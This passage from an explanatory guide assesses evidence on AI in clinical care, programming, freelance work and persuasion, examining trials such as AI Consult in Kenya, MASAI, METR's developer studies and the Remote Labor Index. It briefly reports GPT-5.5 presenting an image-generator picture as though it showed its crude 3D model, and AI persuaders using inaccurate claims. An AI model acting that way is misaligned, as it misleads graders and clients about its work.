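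Randomising clinicians avoids most of this problem but makes the results less precise. One clinician's patients tend to have similar results, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients who each saw a different clinician. For a later trial of AI Consult, researchers assumed a "design effect" of 1.5, so 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 randomised individually. Randomising whole clinics also stops colleagues from copying each other, but with only 16 clinics, one unusually good manager could skew the result.

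The researchers should also name one primary outcome before they start. If a trial measures 20 independent outcomes and the AI affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

Finally, someone has to find out how the patients fared, preferably without knowing whose care involved the AI. They also need to reach nearly all the patients, because those who don't answer the phone may have recovered and lost interest, or may be in hospital.

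### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial that best fits this description. The trial took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

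AI Consult is part of the clinics' medical record software. During a visit, GPT-4o reads the clinical officer's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. Officers can ignore the advice. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. AI Consult showed a yellow box with advice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The tool probably made a great difference to that child, but we can't tell from one case how often it does so.

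The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two Kenyan family physicians, also blinded, judged each possible failure, and a third settled disagreements.

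Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The trial's main result is an odds ratio, adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For treatment failure, a figure below 1 favours the AI, while in the other rows a figure above 1 means more of the thing named:

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
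|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Better rating for the recorded diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Better rating for the completeness of the note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

Across 2,000 visits, the physicians clearly preferred the notes, diagnoses and plans written with AI. But the last two rows show what officers did, and the trial found no improvement in either. The antibiotic figure comes from a few hundred patients with fever, so the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. The blood pressure figure comes from more than 5,500 adults, so it is harder to dismiss.

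One reason for the gap may be that officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified.

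Another explanation is that most patients at a primary care clinic recover anyway, a point Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better reasoning about a cold, for example, rarely changes the patient's outcome. Penda also audits its clinics and gives its officers regular feedback, so there may have been less to improve than at a typical clinic. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating a condition like high blood pressure, though there is no sign in the trial that officers with AI diagnosed more of it.

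AI Consult may still help patients despite this result. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. They estimate that AI Consult prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. Preventing 5 per 1,000 would be well worth the tool's running cost of 4 cents per patient, but according to NPR, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

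The same caution applies to safety. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but warn against treating the similar numbers as proof that care with AI is equally safe. The trial was too small to detect rare harms and had no non-inferiority margin for safety.

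### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

News about this trial could give readers opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's announcement gives the raw treatment failure rates, which are slightly higher with AI. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The raw odds ratio is (102/4,591) / (94/4,560), or about 1.08.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely cause is that the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. By chance, some clinics had more of the AI officers than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were sicker, the AI group would have had more failures even if the tool helped.

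An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 25 failures in 2,500 patients (1.0%) | 12 in 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 in 1,500 (3.0%) | 60 in 2,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) | 72 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI cuts failures by 20% in each clinic. The combined figures don't show this because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted estimate would find the 20% reduction because it in effect compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the comparisons.

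The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide here, but the raw one still matters. Someone who tried several adjustment methods could pick the most flattering, so researchers should choose the method before they see the results and publish the raw numbers as well. In Kenya, the adjusted interval also includes 1, so even the more favourable figure doesn't establish a benefit.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. Both numbers are small compared with the total number of patients, but not compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group.

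### The earlier study at the same clinics

Results that Korom and colleagues published a year earlier had seemed much more encouraging. They covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. This study was also randomised. Penda split the clinicians within each clinic into two groups, which should have made the groups' patients more alike than in the later trial.

The study's main outcome was clinical errors, which 108 physicians looked for in the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). In absolute terms, the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in roughly 29%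 and 34%.

Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered. The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, physicians preferred the AI group's records, and neither study found a significant benefit in patient outcomes.

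The studies also differed in how hard Penda pushed its staff to use the tool. In the first month of the earlier study, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and showed staff how they ranked against colleagues in acting on red alerts. The 13% reduction comes from the following weeks. The later trial added no such incentives. A clinic that buys the software without coaching its staff shouldn't expect the 13% reduction.

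OpenAI paid for the earlier study, selected the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis, but the blinding is a reasonable safeguard against favouritism. Pairs of raters agreed only a little more often than they would by chance, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, though random disagreement tends to hide a difference rather than create one. A more serious worry is that the raters saw only what the clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, and a clinician can appear to make fewer of these just by writing more down.

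Patients' behaviour can also mislead researchers. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to go elsewhere for care when a physician had rated their medicines as inappropriate (7.9%) than when the medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). Some patients probably wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and looked elsewhere if the clinic refused. A trial that counted visits to other clinics as failures could therefore have penalised good prescribing.

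### The study in Kano

A Nigerian study checked whether better records mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with two private clinics in the city of Kano. They had a doctor examine every patient that an AI-assisted health worker had seen:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a care plan with a provisional diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
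2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. This produced one plan without AI and one with it for the same patient.
3. A doctor at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The workers' plans never affected anyone's care.
4. Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.
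5. With the results in hand, the doctor rated the worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order.
6. Academic physicians who had never met the patients rated both plans for 59 of them from the written notes.

The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and the diagnoses for 41%, and said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care.

The doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans written with AI. They found an error in 64% of the plans written without AI, so there was plenty to correct. With AI, the share fell by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

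The academic physicians were much more impressed. The best comparison uses the 59 patients whose plans both groups rated:

| Share of plans with a problem | Academic physicians, from notes | Doctors who examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, without AI | 63% | 93% |
| Change with AI | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Risk of long-term harm, without AI | 20% | 47% |
| Change with AI | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |

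Only the two changes in the academics' column are statistically significant. The researchers chose these patients either for the high harm scores the clinic doctors had given or for a large change between the two plans, so the 93% doesn't show that those doctors were stricter.

The disagreement is also less certain than it looks, because there were only 59 patients. The confidence intervals for any error overlap, running from about −24 to −7 points for the academics and −13 to +6 for the doctors. But when asked which of the two plans would do less harm, the academics clearly favoured the AI-assisted one, while the doctors leaned slightly, but not significantly, towards the other.

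The academics may have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the doctors had met the patients. They may have known that the patients wouldn't take the extra pills, or that blood pressure had little to do with why they had come.

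### What the laboratory tests found

The laboratory tests are useful because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. They gave mixed results:

- **Malaria.** The AI led workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that one case, it had told the worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.
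- **Anaemia.** Workers added 27 tests, of which one was positive. That is about 4%, compared with 11% when the researchers tested adults with relevant symptoms, so the AI was worse at picking patients than a simple symptom checklist.
- **Urinary infection.** Workers added 15 tests, of which one was positive, or about 7%, compared with 4% in the researchers' screening. Since each test costs about 50 cents, the extra ones may still have been worthwhile.

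Overall, the AI didn't significantly change the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues also found that the AI made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of the ones they followed brought the plans closer. Choosing at random would have given 53%, so the workers hardly filtered the advice. This is a problem for any claim that a system is safe because a person checks it, at least when that person has less training than the task demands.

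The study has important limits. It took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare, so the AI had few chances to catch a missed case. The health workers knew that their plans wouldn't be used, and they saw sicker patients than they normally would. They said they would have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor. For the first few weeks, a software error always showed the doctors the plan without AI first, so the researchers left those patients out of the doctors' ratings, which reduced the sample from 660 to 491. The doctors' own plans aren't ground truth, because a health worker who disagreed with a doctor may sometimes have been right.

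### What ratings of records can miss

The Kano results weaken any study that grades care from records alone. Suppose a woman has had a cough for three days, according to her notes, and the clinician has advised rest and a return visit if it continues. An AI assistant suggests adding that she has no fever and normal oxygen levels, and a reviewer gives the updated record full marks. But nobody asked about her weight, and she has lost ten kilos and has tuberculosis. Neither the assistant nor the reviewer could see the mistake, because the weight loss isn't in the record.

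When reviewers judge care from the notes, an assistant that reads those notes is especially likely to benefit, because it improves them, probably by standards similar to the reviewers' own. In the later Kenyan trial, officers could copy its suggestions into the record. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the visits as well, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the assistant may have taught clinicians to write in a way that a language model rates more highly.

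Record reviews are still worth doing because they are cheap enough to cover thousands of visits, and some errors, such as a dangerous dose for a child, are clear from the record itself. If only the records improve, that supports the claim that clinicians document and plan better with AI. To claim that they treat patients better, a developer should have someone else examine a random sample of the patients, or use laboratory tests or later events that don't depend on the original notes. The Boston study of AMIE has the same weakness as a record review for the half of its patients whose final diagnosis no test confirmed.

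Clinicians' opinions of the tool are even weaker evidence. In the earlier Kenyan study, every clinician in the AI group who answered the survey said it improved their care, and the workers in Kano were almost as positive.

### A chatbot that takes the history

A Chinese trial tested whether a chatbot called PreA would save time, and it did. PreA questions patients before they see a hospital specialist, then writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with staff help, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

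Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). The reduction appeared at both hospitals and across age, income and education groups. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the PreA reports than the usual ones, but they still saved about 24% of their time per patient, a real benefit for a specialist who sees nearly 30 people in a shift.

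Patients used the PreA chatbot for an average of 3.5 minutes, which raised their total time answering questions from 4.4 minutes to about 6.7. They didn't seem to mind, since they rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without PreA.

Specialists' ratings of how well the referral report helped them coordinate care rose from 1.73 to 3.69 out of 5. The trial reported this as a 113% increase, its most dramatic figure but also its weakest. Basu's (2026) commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, which almost any real report would beat. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the scores would be 0.73 and 2.69, and the increase would be 268%. The difference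 of about two points is a fairer measure.

Basu also notes that patients knew whether they had used PreA, and doctors could easily tell a full report from an almost empty one. This knowledge could have influenced the ratings, but could hardly have influenced the consultation times, which came from the chatbot platform and hospital records.

Patients who used PreA alone did about as well as those who had staff to help them, so the trial supports the claim that patients can operate it on their own. It doesn't show that PreA takes a history as well as a primary care doctor does, because no primary care doctor took one in the control group. Tao and colleagues nevertheless describe PreA as doing that doctor's work. Its reports openly disagreed with specialists' notes in at most 6% of cases, but many notes had nothing to compare them with, and the specialists had read the reports first. The trial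 also didn't measure whether patients got the right diagnosis. Visits were 76 seconds shorter, which is an improvement if the chatbot had already asked the routine questions, but not if specialists used to discover something in that time.

### AI in breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial has the strongest evidence of any trial discussed here, and it tested image-reading software rather than a chatbot. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, AI software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

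*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final trial results for more than 105,000 women. Earlier results showed that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut readings by 44%, from 2 per woman to about 1.1, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* adds that false positives did not increase.

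Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the primary outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if the woman has no further screening. Some are new, but others were already present and the screening missed them. Interval cancers are a very good measure of a screening system because doctors will eventually find a missed cancer that grows, whatever the AI or the radiologists concluded from the scan.

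*AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports a trial in which there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than an accepted margin.

Several headlines went further and said AI cut interval cancers by 12%. The rates imply about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. A rough calculation from those counts gives a ratio of the two rates with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, and AusDoc reports 21% fewer large ones.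 These results are encouraging because they also favor AI, but they rest on even smaller numbers.

The more modest claim is still impressive. A screening programme used little more than half the usual number of readings, and any increase in missed cancers was smaller than the researchers had decided would matter. The result applies to one product, Transpara version 1.7.0, in a country where two radiologists normally read every scan. A programme in a country where one radiologist reads each scan would have no second reading to save and would need its own evidence about accuracy.

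### The diagnostic software that only saved time

In September 2026 several outlets reported that, in a trial called ALLIANCE, certified diagnostic software made doctors faster but not more accurate. According to RheumNow, the doctors worked on written case scenarios, not with patients. GPT-4 underwent the same kind of test with 50 physicians in 2024. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) took the ALLIANCE result as evidence that AI's abilities fail to carry over to "real clinical workflows", but the trial did not test the software in those workflows.

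In one study, 82 doctors diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first without help and then with either their usual resources or Prof. Valmed, a language model cleared by European regulators for medical diagnosis. Their most likely diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% with the usual resources, according to ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease*. Both groups had been right in about 23% of cases without help, so the two kinds of help improved accuracy about equally. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds with their usual resources.

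The software working alone also scored 33.3%. On these cases it was no more accurate than doctors using a search engine and their usual references, so the doctors who used it can't have lost much accuracy by failing to follow its answers. A newer or better model might have helped them more. The finding about time is useful for a clinic that wants quicker look-ups, but the software showed no advantage in accuracy, the primary outcome, so its certificate evidently didn't guarantee one.

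### Whether the AI helped a clinician or replaced one

Most of these studies tested AI as a helper, which limits what they can say about AI working alone:

| Study | What the researchers randomised | What the AI did | Who remained responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult in Kenya (both studies) | Clinicians | Checked notes and raised alerts | The same clinician as before |
| Kano | The order of the two plans | Commented on a draft plan | A doctor, who treated every patient |
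| PreA | Patients | Took a history and wrote a report | A specialist, who saw every patient |
| MASAI | Women attending screening | Scored scans and marked suspicious areas | At least one radiologist per scan |
| ALLIANCE | Doctors | Suggested diagnoses for written cases | The doctor, with no real patient |

MASAI comes closest to testing AI in a clinician's place, because for most women the software replaced the second radiologist. The comparison group kept both radiologists, which allowed the researchers to show that little was lost. To justify removing the remaining radiologist as well, a screening programme would need a trial that had the software alone read some women's low-scoring scans and counted the interval cancers again.

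## Measuring results in software, freelance work and persuasion

Most professions have no outcome measure as clear as interval cancers, but a tester can time the work, check whether a client would accept it, or count the money it raises. On these measures, AI tools slowed experienced programmers in early 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work for about one in six freelance projects in mid-2026, and a chatbot increased donations far more than professional canvassers did.

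### Timing experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how it worked:

1. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix. The trial covered 246 of them, which took two hours on average.
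2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip matters because earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

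Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The mistake is understandable, because a developer who has just spent 143 minutes on a bug with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. If experts who time their own work can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, a customer's report of time saved is poor evidence.

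The slowdown applies to a narrow group of developers. They knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that the result neither shows that AI is useless in other settings nor rules out a speed-up from later models.

### Repeating the trial with newer tools

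METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR had a more serious reason to distrust them. Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were withholding some tasks from the study for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take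 20.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others started an AI agent on one task and did something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken.

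METR now believes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. The 19% slowdown, measured with tools from the first half of 2025, was therefore a poor guide to current tools within about seven months of publication. Quoting it in December 2026 as a general fact about AI and programmers is misleading.

### Looking for a replacement design

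Asking people is the easiest alternative. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise do, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data they could have read in a spreadsheet.

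Both sets of answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. They could inspect public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Another option is to give everyone the same task and vary which AI model they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI, which removes the main reason people refuse to take part. But this design measures only how much better one model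 is than another, so a buyer deciding whether to use AI at all still needs a comparison with a group that works without it.

METR has also tried measuring a whole organisation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

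Newer tools don't help every team, though. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that an AI agent didn't help industrial robotics developers finish more tasks, finish them faster or produce solutions that worked better. Inexperience with agents was a major factor, so these developers may improve with practice. To find out whether AI will speed up its own programmers, a company would do better to run a small trial than to rely on METR's old result or the survey.

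### Whether a client would accept the work

The natural outcome measure for a freelancer is whether the client accepts the work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes fairly close to measuring this. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes a brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone.

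Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if most of them think that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate".

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were basic. Nearly 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

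The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher scores for newer models: 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT‑5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for the best system in July. Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but a rough calculation from Fable 5's 38 passes in 240 projects gives 12% to 21%, so the rise since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

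Some of the rise came from a better set-up. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the first round. A client can buy this set-up too, but should include failed attempts in the cost. If each attempt cost $100, a success rate of 15.8% would mean spending about $630 per accepted project, which is also the average price of the professionals' work. The client would get much better value by using AI only for the kinds of project it usually gets right. In the first round, these included logos, sound effects and interactive charts.

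### Why acceptance and preference give such different scores

GPT‑5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the RLI. Both scores are supposed to measure the share of work that is at least as good as a professional's, so the gap needs explaining.

Much of the difference between the GDPval and RLI results probably comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the RLI includes a lot of video, audio, architecture and 3D design. RLI projects also take people longer, but length explains less than one might expect, because AI success rates on the RLI didn't fall as projects got longer.

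Results also depend on what graders are asked. Graders choosing the better of two reports can let strengths offset weaknesses, so a clear layout might make up for a missing table. Asking whether a client would accept the work instead requires every essential part to meet a minimum standard. A client who ordered five files can't use a delivery of four, however good those four are.

Graders also have to open the submitted files. For a bathroom redesign, GPT‑5.5 supplied an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model itself was crude and misshapen. A grader who compared only the pictures might well have preferred the AI's.

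This is one reason the RLI still uses human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human pass rate on older models. It then gave GPT‑5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from human evaluators. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may still help a developer compare them, as GDPval's automated grader can. If GDPval's grader produced GPT‑5.5's score on that benchmark, it could account for part of the gap.

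To find out how much each of these matters, a tester could have the same people grade the same work both ways.

Partial credit can mislead in a similar way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Hong later found that no model met the standard for employees. The two results are compatible because a manager might still send back a research plan that earns two-thirds of the marks.

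The RLI has its own weaknesses. Its evaluators stand in for clients and spend an average of 11 minutes on each judgement. They also know which work is the professional's, so any prejudice against AI could lower the score. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

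The test also leaves out projects that require talking to the client. This could lower the AI's score, since a real client might ask for one correction and then accept the work, but it also means the AI doesn't have to find out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on the RLI, GDPval and a third test wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

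### Persuading people to change their minds and donate

AI has a much stronger claim to professional-level performance in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first appeared in June 2026 under the broader title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

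The human persuaders were strong. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations and earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
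|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |

People can change their answer on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After the chat, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

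That is more than three times the canvassers' effect, but the ratio is imprecise because their effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is the better figure to quote, and even the low end of that interval is a large advantage.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The result still matters, because a charity has no reason to slow its chatbot down. But the experiment banned pasting, so canvassers who could send prepared text might close some of the gap.

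The result has other limits:

- **Medium.** The canvassers had to type to strangers. They might do better face to face, or with people who already trust them.
- **Stakes.** Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment.
- **Duration.** When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations.
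- **Honesty.** Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Donations don't show whether the fundraiser told the truth, so a charity would have to check that separately.

### Which claim each study supports

All three studies compare the AI's results with those of skilled people on a measure chosen beforehand, and none relies on users' opinions of the AI. But in METR's study, developers remained in charge of the work, so even a large speed-up would have shown only that AI helps programmers, not that it can program as well as they do. In the other two, the AI worked alone and people did the same job for comparison, which a claim of professional-level performance requires.

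| Study | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers on code they knew well | AI slows programmers down today |
| Remote Labor Index | With a generous budget, Fable 5 can match the professional's work on about 16% of these projects | AI can do a freelancer's job, or is useless for freelance work |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | In a short text chat, AI persuades strangers to give more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers do | AI is a better fundraiser than a professional |

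## Setting the margin and the number of cases

Hackenburg and colleagues could report that AI raised more money than the canvassers, since the whole confidence interval for the difference was above zero. Most sellers claim only that their system does *as well as* qualified people, and they often support this with a test that found no significant difference, which may be only because the sample was small.

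### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

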